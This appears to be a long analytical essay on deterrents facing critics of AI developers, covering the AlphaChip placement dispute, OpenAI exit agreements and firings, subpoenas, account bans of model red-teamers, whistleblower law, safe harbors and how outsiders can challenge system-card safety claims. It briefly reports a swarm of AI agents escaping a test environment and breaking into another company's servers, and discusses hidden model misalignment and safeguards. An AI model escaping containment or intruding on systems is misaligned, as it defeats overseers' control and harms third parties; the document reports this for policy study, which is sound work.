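The Google team's paper *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) cites as evidence a blind study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Chatterjee criticised what appears to be the same study in an email in June 2021. He wrote that AlphaChip's 13 first places came from eight different versions of the method, while the commercial tools ran on default settings. He added that about a third of one tool's runs had failed and that the team had counted them as losses.

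Using several versions can make a big difference. Suppose two methods are equally good, but one gets k attempts at each block and the other gets one. The best layout will come from the first method with probability

k / (k + 1)

If two methods were equally good but the first got two attempts at each block and the second got one, the first would win about 13 blocks out of 20. Outsiders cannot check whether extra attempts explain Google's result, because the vendors' licences prohibit publishing such comparisons.

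After the *Nature* paper came out, Chatterjee and several colleagues wrote a rebuttal called "Stronger Baselines". They reported that RePlAce achieved 26 percent better wirelength than AlphaChip on public test designs, with about 100,000 times less computing. They also found that simulated annealing beat AlphaChip with six hours of computing, even when AlphaChip had 48 hours of pre-training and six more on the block itself.

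In November 2021, Chatterjee and his colleagues asked Google for permission to publish their rebuttal. A committee refused early the next year because the draft's conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments", according to a court declaration that Goldie and colleagues quote. Goldie and colleagues also say they had given the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the rebuttal's version of simulated annealing. They call the committee independent, but Chatterjee had objected that its chairman reported to Dean. Somebody later leaked a draft of the rebuttal.

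### Chatterjee's dismissal and lawsuit

In November 2020 Chatterjee, who also argued that the method was no better than its rivals, warned senior managers that Google might mislead a design-software company with which it was discussing a $120 million cloud-computing deal. He raised the possibility of fraud. By his account, one of the managers, Eli Collins, defended him as a sceptical researcher with reasonable worries.

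On 15 April 2021 Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning for, among other things, "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". According to the warning, his performance rating and pay would suffer and he could not be promoted that year. A Google investigator declared under penalty of perjury that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence to support his suspicion of fraud. Chatterjee swears that he never said this.

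When the committee rejected the rebuttal in March 2022, Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company. Google fired him the same month, according to *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023), a Bloomberg report in The Star. His complaint dates the firing to 23 May, which must be an error because he sued on 6 May. He also alleges that Google denied one of his co-authors a promotion for spending too much time on the rebuttal.

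In court, Google called the dispute "a disagreement between scientists" and an internal matter. Judge Frederick Chung wrote in a tentative ruling in July 2023 that an internal personnel matter can also involve someone reporting suspected illegal conduct. He let the whistleblower and wrongful-termination claims go ahead, though the court had already dismissed others at Google's request. He did not decide whether the *Nature* paper was wrong or the firing was illegal. There seems to be no public report of a verdict or settlement since.

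Google said it objected to the accusation of fraud. Chatterjee could have shown that AlphaChip performed worse than older methods without questioning its inventors' honesty, and that might have been safer for him. But the California law he is relying on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. Publishing a mistaken paper is usually legal, so the law may not protect an employee who says only that the science is wrong.

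### The first outside test

Andrew Kahng, a professor at UC San Diego, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written a commentary in the same issue urging others to replicate the results. His group had developed RePlAce, so he had an interest in the outcome.

Google released code in January 2022 but supplied two important parts as programs that outsiders could run but not read. Kahng's group reconstructed those parts, with Google engineers answering their questions, and presented its first results in 2023. The group had no TPU blocks, so it used other chip designs, and found that human experts, simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence generally did better than Google's code. Kahng retracted his *Nature* commentary. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes the reconstruction, these results and a much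 larger retest finished in 2025.

### Igor Markov's critique and *Nature*'s inquiry

In *The False Dawn* (2023), Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, combined the San Diego results with the leaked rebuttal and argued that the integrity of the *Nature* paper was "substantially undermined". The journal version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, followed in November 2024.

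Markov's most useful criticisms concern the methods that AlphaChip had supposedly beaten. Google's version of simulated annealing could swap, shift and mirror macros, but it lacked two kinds of move that improve the results. RePlAce's developers had designed it to place cells individually, but Google ran it on clusters of cells. Markov also accused Google's team of cherry-picking and misreporting. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and point out that Markov collected no new data.

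They also say that Markov is a high-level employee of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software that competes with AlphaChip, and that he did not disclose in his critique that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines". His co-authorship matters because much of his argument rests on separate teams having reached the same conclusion. He belonged to one of those teams, and the San Diego group had built its annealing program from that team's description. The two groups ran their own experiments, so their agreement is still evidence, but it is weaker than a reader of the critique would have thought.

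On 20 September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper saying that its performance claims "have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating. The inquiry included a second round of peer review. According to Goldie and colleagues, it ended in April 2024, when an editor told them "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the authors. Markov answered that the addendum mostly repeated old arguments and added results for one more secret TPU block.

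The editors' decision is evidence against the accusations of misconduct, but it is weaker evidence about whether AlphaChip beats a good version of simulated annealing, which has to be tested with experiments.

### Whether the critics tested AlphaChip fairly

Goldie and colleagues objected that Kahng's group had not run the method described in *Nature*. They said the group had skipped pre-training, and compared this to testing the Go program AlphaGo before it had ever seen a game. They also said the group had used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped training too early. The group's test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's used technology below 7 nanometres.

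The critics had reasons for some of these choices. According to Google's instructions, training from scratch gave results at least as good as the published ones, and Google had not yet released a pre-trained model. But neither fact showed that pre-training was useless.

Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024, and Cheng and colleagues used it in the retest. They ran 256 collecting programs, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept to 8 graphics processors because Google researchers had recommended that number in 2022. A journal accepted the retest in December 2025, after two rounds of peer review.

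The main comparison covered three chip designs in three manufacturing technologies, for nine tests in all. The table shows the results for one test, a processor called BlackParrot in 45-nanometre technology. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Wire (metres) | Proxy cost | Combined delay (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip without pre-training | 47.8 | 1.057 | 1,203 | 19,068 |
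| AlphaChip with pre-training | 33.2 | 0.970 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 0.878 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 1.151 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's tool | 23.1 | 1.024 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 1.263 | 322 | none counted |

Pre-training shortened the wires by 31 percent, so Goldie and colleagues were right that leaving it out had been unfair to AlphaChip. But pre-trained AlphaChip still produced longer wires than simulated annealing and a higher proxy cost, the measure both methods were trying to minimise, and it used 24 times as much computing. Annealing did much worse than AlphaChip on delay. The human expert and Cadence's tool beat both methods on wire length and delay.

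In the nine tests, simulated annealing had the best proxy cost in six and Cadence's tool had the shortest wires in eight. Cheng and colleagues also report that pre-trained AlphaChip beat annealing on combined delay in six tests, although their table seems to show five at most.

To check whether they were running AlphaChip properly, the critics tested it on a 7-nanometre version of a processor called Ariane, the one modern block that Google had made public. Google's best published run had a proxy cost of 0.787, where lower is better. The critics got 0.761 with pre-trained AlphaChip and 0.750 with simulated annealing. Their AlphaChip result was better than Google's, so it is hard to argue that they handicapped it. Google pre-trained the released model on 20 of its own TPU blocks, so the model had probably not been trained on Ariane, and if it had, that would only have helped AlphaChip.

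In 2023 Cheng and colleagues reported that Google's code used component positions from commercial software, a step missing from the *Nature* paper, and that these positions shortened the wires by up to 10 percent. But Goldie and colleagues removed the step and saw no harm to their results. In the retest, Cheng and colleagues found no benefit from it either, though they used newer code and a different design.

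They also examined how well the proxy predicts what designers care about. For 30 AlphaChip layouts of one chip, they calculated Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, the chance that the layout with the better proxy cost is also better on the real measure is

(1 + τ) / 2

For wirelength, τ was 0.40, which means the layout with the lower proxy cost was the better one in about 70 percent of pairs. For the most delayed signal, τ was 0.05, or about 53 percent of pairs, which is barely better than chance. In *Nature*, AlphaChip beat the human designers most clearly on this second measure. Goldie and colleagues reply that proxies in machine learning are often weak but still useful. The test included only layouts with a fairly low proxy cost, which may have made the relationship look weaker than it is.

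### What the tests leave open

We can be fairly confident that the version of AlphaChip that Google released is not generally better than good existing methods on the designs outsiders have tried. Outsiders have not been able to test whether it is better on TPU blocks. It is also unclear how much it would improve with more pre-training. When Cheng and colleagues tried pre-training the program themselves, it failed on their more varied sets of designs and on their largest chip, and they do not know whether more computing would have fixed this.

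Google's best argument is that it uses the method. Goldie and colleagues count 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of TPU. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that the layouts have improved with each generation. Markov suggested that Google might be using its own inferior tool on blocks where the tool does little harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, arguing that TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project that Google cares about far more than a research paper.

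Google probably would not knowingly accept bad layouts, but using layouts from the paper's method in real chips shows only that they were good enough to manufacture. A commercial tool might have done as well or better, and Google has not published a comparison that would settle this.

By November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published work in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* claims. Researchers are still applying reinforcement learning to chip placement. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first program to take this approach but says that it learns inefficiently. The paper treats expert-level placement as an unsolved problem.

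### What the critics gained and lost

Chatterjee lost his job, and "Stronger Baselines" never appeared in a journal or at a conference, so he got little of the usual credit for a refutation. In the formula pV − K − qL, an employer can reduce p almost to zero by refusing permission to publish.

Kahng did better. His group got an invited conference paper and a journal article out of the dispute, and his job was not at risk. But he had to retract his own commentary, and the work took more than three years, whereas Carlini and his co-authors broke an image-classifier defense in less than three weeks of one person's time. Computing was also expensive. At Google's cloud prices, the pre-trained AlphaChip run in the table would cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for simulated annealing.

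Markov published his critique in *Communications of the ACM*, a widely read computing magazine, and did not have to pay for experiments, but he faced public criticism over his undisclosed interests. Although those interests do not make his technical points wrong, they gave Google's side an easy reason to distrust him.

The *Nature* paper still stands, and its authors say that it has inspired an "explosion" of work on AI for chip design.

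### How outsiders were able to test it

Kahng's group had an unusual amount of help. Google released most of the code and one modern block, and its engineers spent months answering questions and ran some of the group's data through their own system. Carlini got much less help from the Sabre team. Starting in 2022, Cadence and Synopsys also relaxed their rules, which let Kahng's group publish the scripts it used to run the companies' software.

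The critics also had trouble sharing their materials. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for files they needed to reproduce the 2023 results and did not get them. Cheng and colleagues have since put the retest's code and data online, but they published the 12-nanometre results only in relative form because those results depend on a manufacturer's confidential technology.

Even with this help, the San Diego group could test AlphaChip only on chips that weren't Google's. Chatterjee's team had been able to run it on blocks from Google's TPUs, but needed the company's permission to share its results.

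## Contractual, legal and access risks for critics of AI developers

Google refused to let Satrajit Chatterjee's team publish a rebuttal of the chip-design paper, and later fired him. AI developers can also discourage critics, intentionally or not, through the contracts that departing employees sign, lawsuits, and rules about who may use their models and for what. In the formula pV − K − qL, most of these powers increase q, the chance of retaliation, or L, the loss it would cause.

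### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees of AI companies often receive part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company. Equity *vests* once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and people normally keep their vested equity when they leave. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Vox described as "likely worth millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

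Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Even a 5 percent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about $100,000, which is more than most people would pay to publish a critical paper.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely.

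On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from the promise not to criticise it. Anyone still under the agreement would have been unable to say so, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Fallout*, pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the majority included the best-known safety researchers.

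The threat to take former employees' equity could have deterred criticism even if, as Altman stated, OpenAI never took anyone's. If every former employee had kept quiet, the company would never have needed to carry out the threat. OpenAI had good reasons to stop people from revealing trade secrets or security details, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement can do that. A ban on criticism also covers opinions about facts that are already public.

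In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that sweeping confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns. The letter is direct testimony that some insiders were holding back, but it doesn't show how many or what they would have said.

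### Dismissals with two explanations

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

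Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate after a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

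Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable by people. He says the company told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an OpenAI computing error had left accessible to her, and that she reported it within minutes. These details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. They help whistleblowers and clearly take the researchers' side.

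OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator needs rules about who may share what, and someone who breaks those rules may deserve to lose their job. But if Korbak's account is accurate, employees now have reason to say as little as possible to evaluators, even when the company has asked them to cooperate. The three researchers wrote that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. They are well placed to know, but nobody has measured the effect.

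Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case that is just as hard to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The timing alone is not enough to tell whether she was fired for her objections, because an executive who often objects to launches will probably have objected to one recently whenever she is fired, whatever the reason.

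Some insiders who speak out receive enormous attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter warning about the race to build more powerful AI. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators together behind a single bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the city council in October. As the press described it, though, his letter was a general warning and did not refute any particular safety claim. He had also already given up his job, which a critic still at the company would be risking.

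### Subpoenas from OpenAI

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and people outside a lawsuit can receive one. In August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, one addressed to him and the other to Encode, the AI safety nonprofit where he is general counsel. Encode had criticised OpenAI's restructuring plan and worked on SB 53, a California bill to regulate frontier developers. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, describes being subpoenaed as nerve-racking for Calvin.

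In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi quotes Calvin's account of how a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner, with a demand that included all his private communications about SB 53. Calvin waited until the governor had signed the bill to publicise this, because he didn't want to distract from it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that using a sheriff to serve them was standard procedure, that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that it had not opposed SB 53. The Decoder reported these explanations in *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

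Kwon's explanation accounts for why OpenAI asked about Musk's money. It less clearly explains why OpenAI needed everything Calvin had written privately about a state bill, unless it suspected that a competitor was behind his work on the bill too. OpenAI may have sincerely believed this and still have frightened people who had no connection with Musk.

A subpoena can harm a critic even if it never leads to a lawsuit. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, another nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he said insurers refused to cover the group because of news coverage about the subpoena. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable might be one way to silence it. He also denied any sympathy for Musk, saying his group had written that Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

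These critics were all challenging OpenAI's corporate plans or lobbying for a law. None had refuted a technical claim, and a researcher with a paper about a model's behaviour might be less likely to be subpoenaed. But researchers would have seen the news, which could discourage them from publishing such a paper.

### Lawsuits based on terms of service

X Corp, the social media company that Musk bought in 2022, went further and sued a critic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in 2023. The center had used software to collect posts from X, then published reports accusing the company of leaving up hate speech and disinformation. X sued for breach of contract, since its terms of service prohibited this kind of collection, and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking.

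Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against hate speech researchers in March 2024. He relied on a California law that lets defendants quickly end a lawsuit that targets their statements on matters of public interest, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. "This case is about punishing the defendants for their speech," he wrote. X appealed, arguing that it had sued over data security. The appeal still seems to be pending.

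The Center won the first round, but a California ruling is of limited help to a critic who is sued abroad, and these fights can be expensive. Media Matters, a watchdog that has also criticized X, had persuaded a US court to block X from suing it in other countries. In December 2025 an appeals court overturned that order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it, leaving X free to continue its lawsuits in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

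These disputes concerned a social network, but an AI developer could make the same two claims against a researcher who broke its terms while testing a model. OpenAI has made a related argument, though as a defendant and not in a suit against a researcher. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the company told the court that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

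### Account bans

A developer can stop someone from testing its models by closing their account, without going to court. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited most attempts to make a model produce forbidden output. The group knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, closed such accounts most often.

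Most of the researchers wanted to remain anonymous, but Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, did not. He and Gary Marcus had shown that Midjourney would produce close copies of copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The lost subscription fees quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You".

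Developers have a reasonable argument for these rules, because a criminal and a safety researcher may type the same request and the company cannot easily tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues accept that the rules aim to prevent misuse. But careful researchers are more likely than criminals to obey the rules, and as a result criminals may exploit weaknesses that no honest person has studied.

The threat of a ban also affects what researchers test. Longpre and colleagues report that most of the testing they knew about focused on OpenAI's models, which were popular and whose rules the company often enforced loosely, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and test on their own computers. Some researchers also preferred to study milder problems, such as harmful text instead of more disturbing images. A developer with strict enforcement and no downloadable model might therefore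 face less criticism than a more open competitor, even if its models were more dangerous.

This evidence comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, so it cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are. Longpre and colleagues admit that the sample is skewed because it leaves out people who decided not to do safety research, which would make deterrence look weaker than it is. But the co-authors were also campaigning for new protections, and people with a bad experience may have been more willing to talk.

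### Dependence on access

Many researchers need a developer's goodwill even if it would never sue or ban them, because developers decide who tests a model before release, who receives free credit for using it and who may examine more than its final answers. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join the company's access programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing, though Longpre and colleagues suggest that a backlog of applications and too few staff may have been part of the reason.

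A small chance of losing access can outweigh a fairly good opportunity. Suppose a critique takes 7 weeks and has an even chance of earning credit worth 20 weeks of work. Without any risk of retaliation, the expected net gain is 10 − 7 = 3 weeks. Now suppose the researcher also needs the developer's models for the next few papers, and would lose the equivalent of 30 weeks if the developer withdrew access. A 5 percent chance of retaliation reduces the expected gain to 1.5 weeks. A 15 percent chance turns it into a loss of 1.5 weeks, and the researcher would do better to work on something else. Uncertainty about how the developer will react can therefore be enough to deter a critique, even if the developer never threatens anybody.

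Job prospects might also discourage criticism. Miserocchi and colleagues found that a paper at ICLR noticeably improves someone's chance of joining a large technology firm, and a young researcher may not want to annoy a future employer. The evidence for this effect is only circumstantial, and there is some evidence against it. Anthropic hired Carlini even though he was known for publicly breaking other people's work. Perhaps developers like to hire people who are good at finding flaws, but they may not treat less famous critics equally well.

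Outside evaluators depend most directly on access. Altman said in September 2026 that giving them "employee-like access" was "a great idea", but companies still choose which evaluators to admit and what to show them.

### What silence can tell us

Nobody can count the papers that frightened researchers never wrote. But we can work out how much deterrence should change our opinion of a claim that no one has refuted. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a safety claim is false. If it is false, somebody will publicly refute it with probability d, and if it is true, nobody will. When no refutation appears, the chance that the claim is false is

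(1 − d) / (2 − d)

If critics have access and feel free to speak, the probability d that they publicly refute a false claim might be 0.8. The absence of a refutation then lowers the chance that the claim is false from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If fear or lack of access reduces d to 0.2, the absence of a refutation lowers that chance only to about 44 percent.

Readers also need to know about these pressures to interpret critics' silence. Before May 2024, people outside OpenAI did not know that its former employees might lose their equity if they spoke out, and could easily have taken the silence of dozens of former staff as a sign that nothing was wrong.

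An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had ever withheld a critical finding and why. This would give a better estimate of d than anecdotes from people who have already decided to speak, though researchers who had signed strict agreements might still be afraid to answer.

### Whistleblower laws

The main protections cover quite different people.

| Protection | Employees | Contractors | Outside researchers |
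|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those who assess, manage or address the most serious risks | No | No |
| Older California law | Anyone who reports a violation of the law | No | No |
| Federal proposals | Yes | Yes, in at least one version | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes | Only for what they learn through their work with the company |
| Developers' own safe harbors | Not intended for them | Not intended for them | Mostly for security research |

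SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, protects covered employees who report a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage. Employers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly on any investigation, and send quarterly summaries to the company's officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

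Critics think California's AI law protects too few whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the law leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors, and employees whose work does not directly address serious safety risks. An engineer whose job isn't safety but who noticed a faulty safety test might therefore have no protection under these provisions.

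The engineer might still have some protection under older California law. SB 53 prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that breaking this rule violates California law, so existing protections apply to any employee who reports it. A false safety claim in a system card could therefore be illegal. But critics often show only that the evidence for a claim is weak, not that the claim is false.

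SB 53 leaves a bigger gap for anyone who wants to publish a refutation. It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who can act on the problem, but it does not give an employee a right to post the evidence online. A regulator may be the best recipient of a dangerous secret, but other researchers cannot check a confidential report, and its author gets no public credit. The attorney general's office also has to understand the reports it receives. It has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

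Several proposals in Congress would offer broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also cover contractors. The draft Great American AI Act contains its own version. None of these had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August.

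Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw the escape of OpenAI's agents and warned the government. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected that employee, because most protections for private-sector workers depend on reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. Chatterjee faced a similar difficulty because he had to argue that he reasonably suspected something illegal.

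The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers a wider group, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a channel for confidential reports. The directive also protects some public disclosures, but usually only if the person has already reported the problem and nobody acted, or if the public is in imminent danger. A researcher who published before reporting the problem would probably not qualify.

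### Safe harbors for outside researchers

Whistleblower laws give very little protection to a professor or student who finds a problem by testing a model from outside the company. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to these researchers. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a developer would not sue researchers who tested its systems in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an independent review of any suspension.

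In return, researchers would have to avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. To stop a company from favouring friendly researchers, a university or nonprofit could decide who qualified. Longpre and colleagues admit that this would not work well if companies chose only a few partners or excluded the most critical organisations.

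Several developers already had safe harbors in March 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into somebody's account. Meta and Anthropic also kept the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which is a serious weakness because a company is most likely to doubt a critic's good faith when the criticism is embarrassing. OpenAI extended its policy to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. Companies can change these policies at any time, so researchers need to check the current version before starting.

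Even a generous safe harbor could not protect anyone from criminal charges, and some kinds of test are illegal in some countries whatever the company says. It would reduce q but do little for p, because researchers would still be testing a model whose inner workings they could not see and which its developer might alter before anyone confirmed the result. Longpre and a larger group therefore also asked for standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer in a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

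Researchers have also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and supporters of a petition wanted an exemption for people who study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that many of the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not section 1201. An exemption would have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit, but a developer could still have closed a researcher's account.

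## Public challenges to frontier developers' safety claims

Very few people publicly challenge a frontier developer's safety claims in detail, and those who do get far less credit than Carlini got for breaking image-classifier defenses. Legal threats and account bans may partly explain this. A more basic problem is that outsiders can check only some of the steps between a test score and the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. The main critics so far have been a man who runs a website, a blogger, a nonprofit that developers give access to, and some researchers at a government institute.

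### What a system card claims

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons. A model would reach CB-2 if it could replace the very specialised experts that a well-funded team would need. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models have reached a lower threshold, for helping people with basic training make known weapons.

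The usual argument for such a claim is that a model capable of the dangerous thing would score at least T on certain tests, and this model scored below T, so it is not capable of it. A critic can question every part of this argument, but has more information about some parts than others.

| Step | What a critic would ask | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Has the developer considered the right people and plans? | The published reasoning |
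| Threshold | How much help is too much? | The published definition, which may contain no number |
| Test | Would a dangerous model do well on it? | Often only a description, because the questions are secret |
| Effort | Did the testers get the model's best performance? | The released model, which may refuse what the tested one answered |
| Interpretation | Why does this score mean the risk is low? | Whatever explanation the developer gives |
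| Safeguards | Do they cover every use of the model? | The public product |

The easiest place to start challenging a safety claim is often the developer's interpretation of its test results. A policy brief from Stanford HAI recommends asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Anyone can ask these questions without special access. Developers often have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since publishing detailed test questions about biological weapons could help someone build one.

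Safeguards are hard to check from outside the company that runs them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the public product during those months would not have revealed the gap.

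Anthropic made the disclosure in a *risk report*, a longer document that covers several models. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out one of its arguments as eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive *misalignment* (a model having goals its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if Claim 3 is wrong. Roughly,

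risk ≈ chance of hidden misalignment × chance that the safeguards fail

With invented values of 2 percent and 40 percent, the risk is 0.8 percent. If a critic showed that the evidence for Claim 3 supports only "below 10 percent", the risk could be as high as 4 percent. That is five times as high, but a company could describe either figure as low. Numbering the claims helps critics say exactly which one they reject. Claim 7, that Anthropic has thought of all the threats that matter, is probably the hardest to refute, because the critic would have to think of an important threat that everyone at the company had missed.

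### Test scores without an explanation

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website on developers' safety practices called AI Lab Watch, reviewed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. His main complaint was that the companies published scores without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe.

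OpenAI reported that its o3 model did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. It still judged that the model was below its high-risk threshold, and did not say what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind reported scores on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic argued that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but that does not rule out Sonnet 4 being dangerous too.

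Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a model one attempt at each AI research task, although a real user can try several times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

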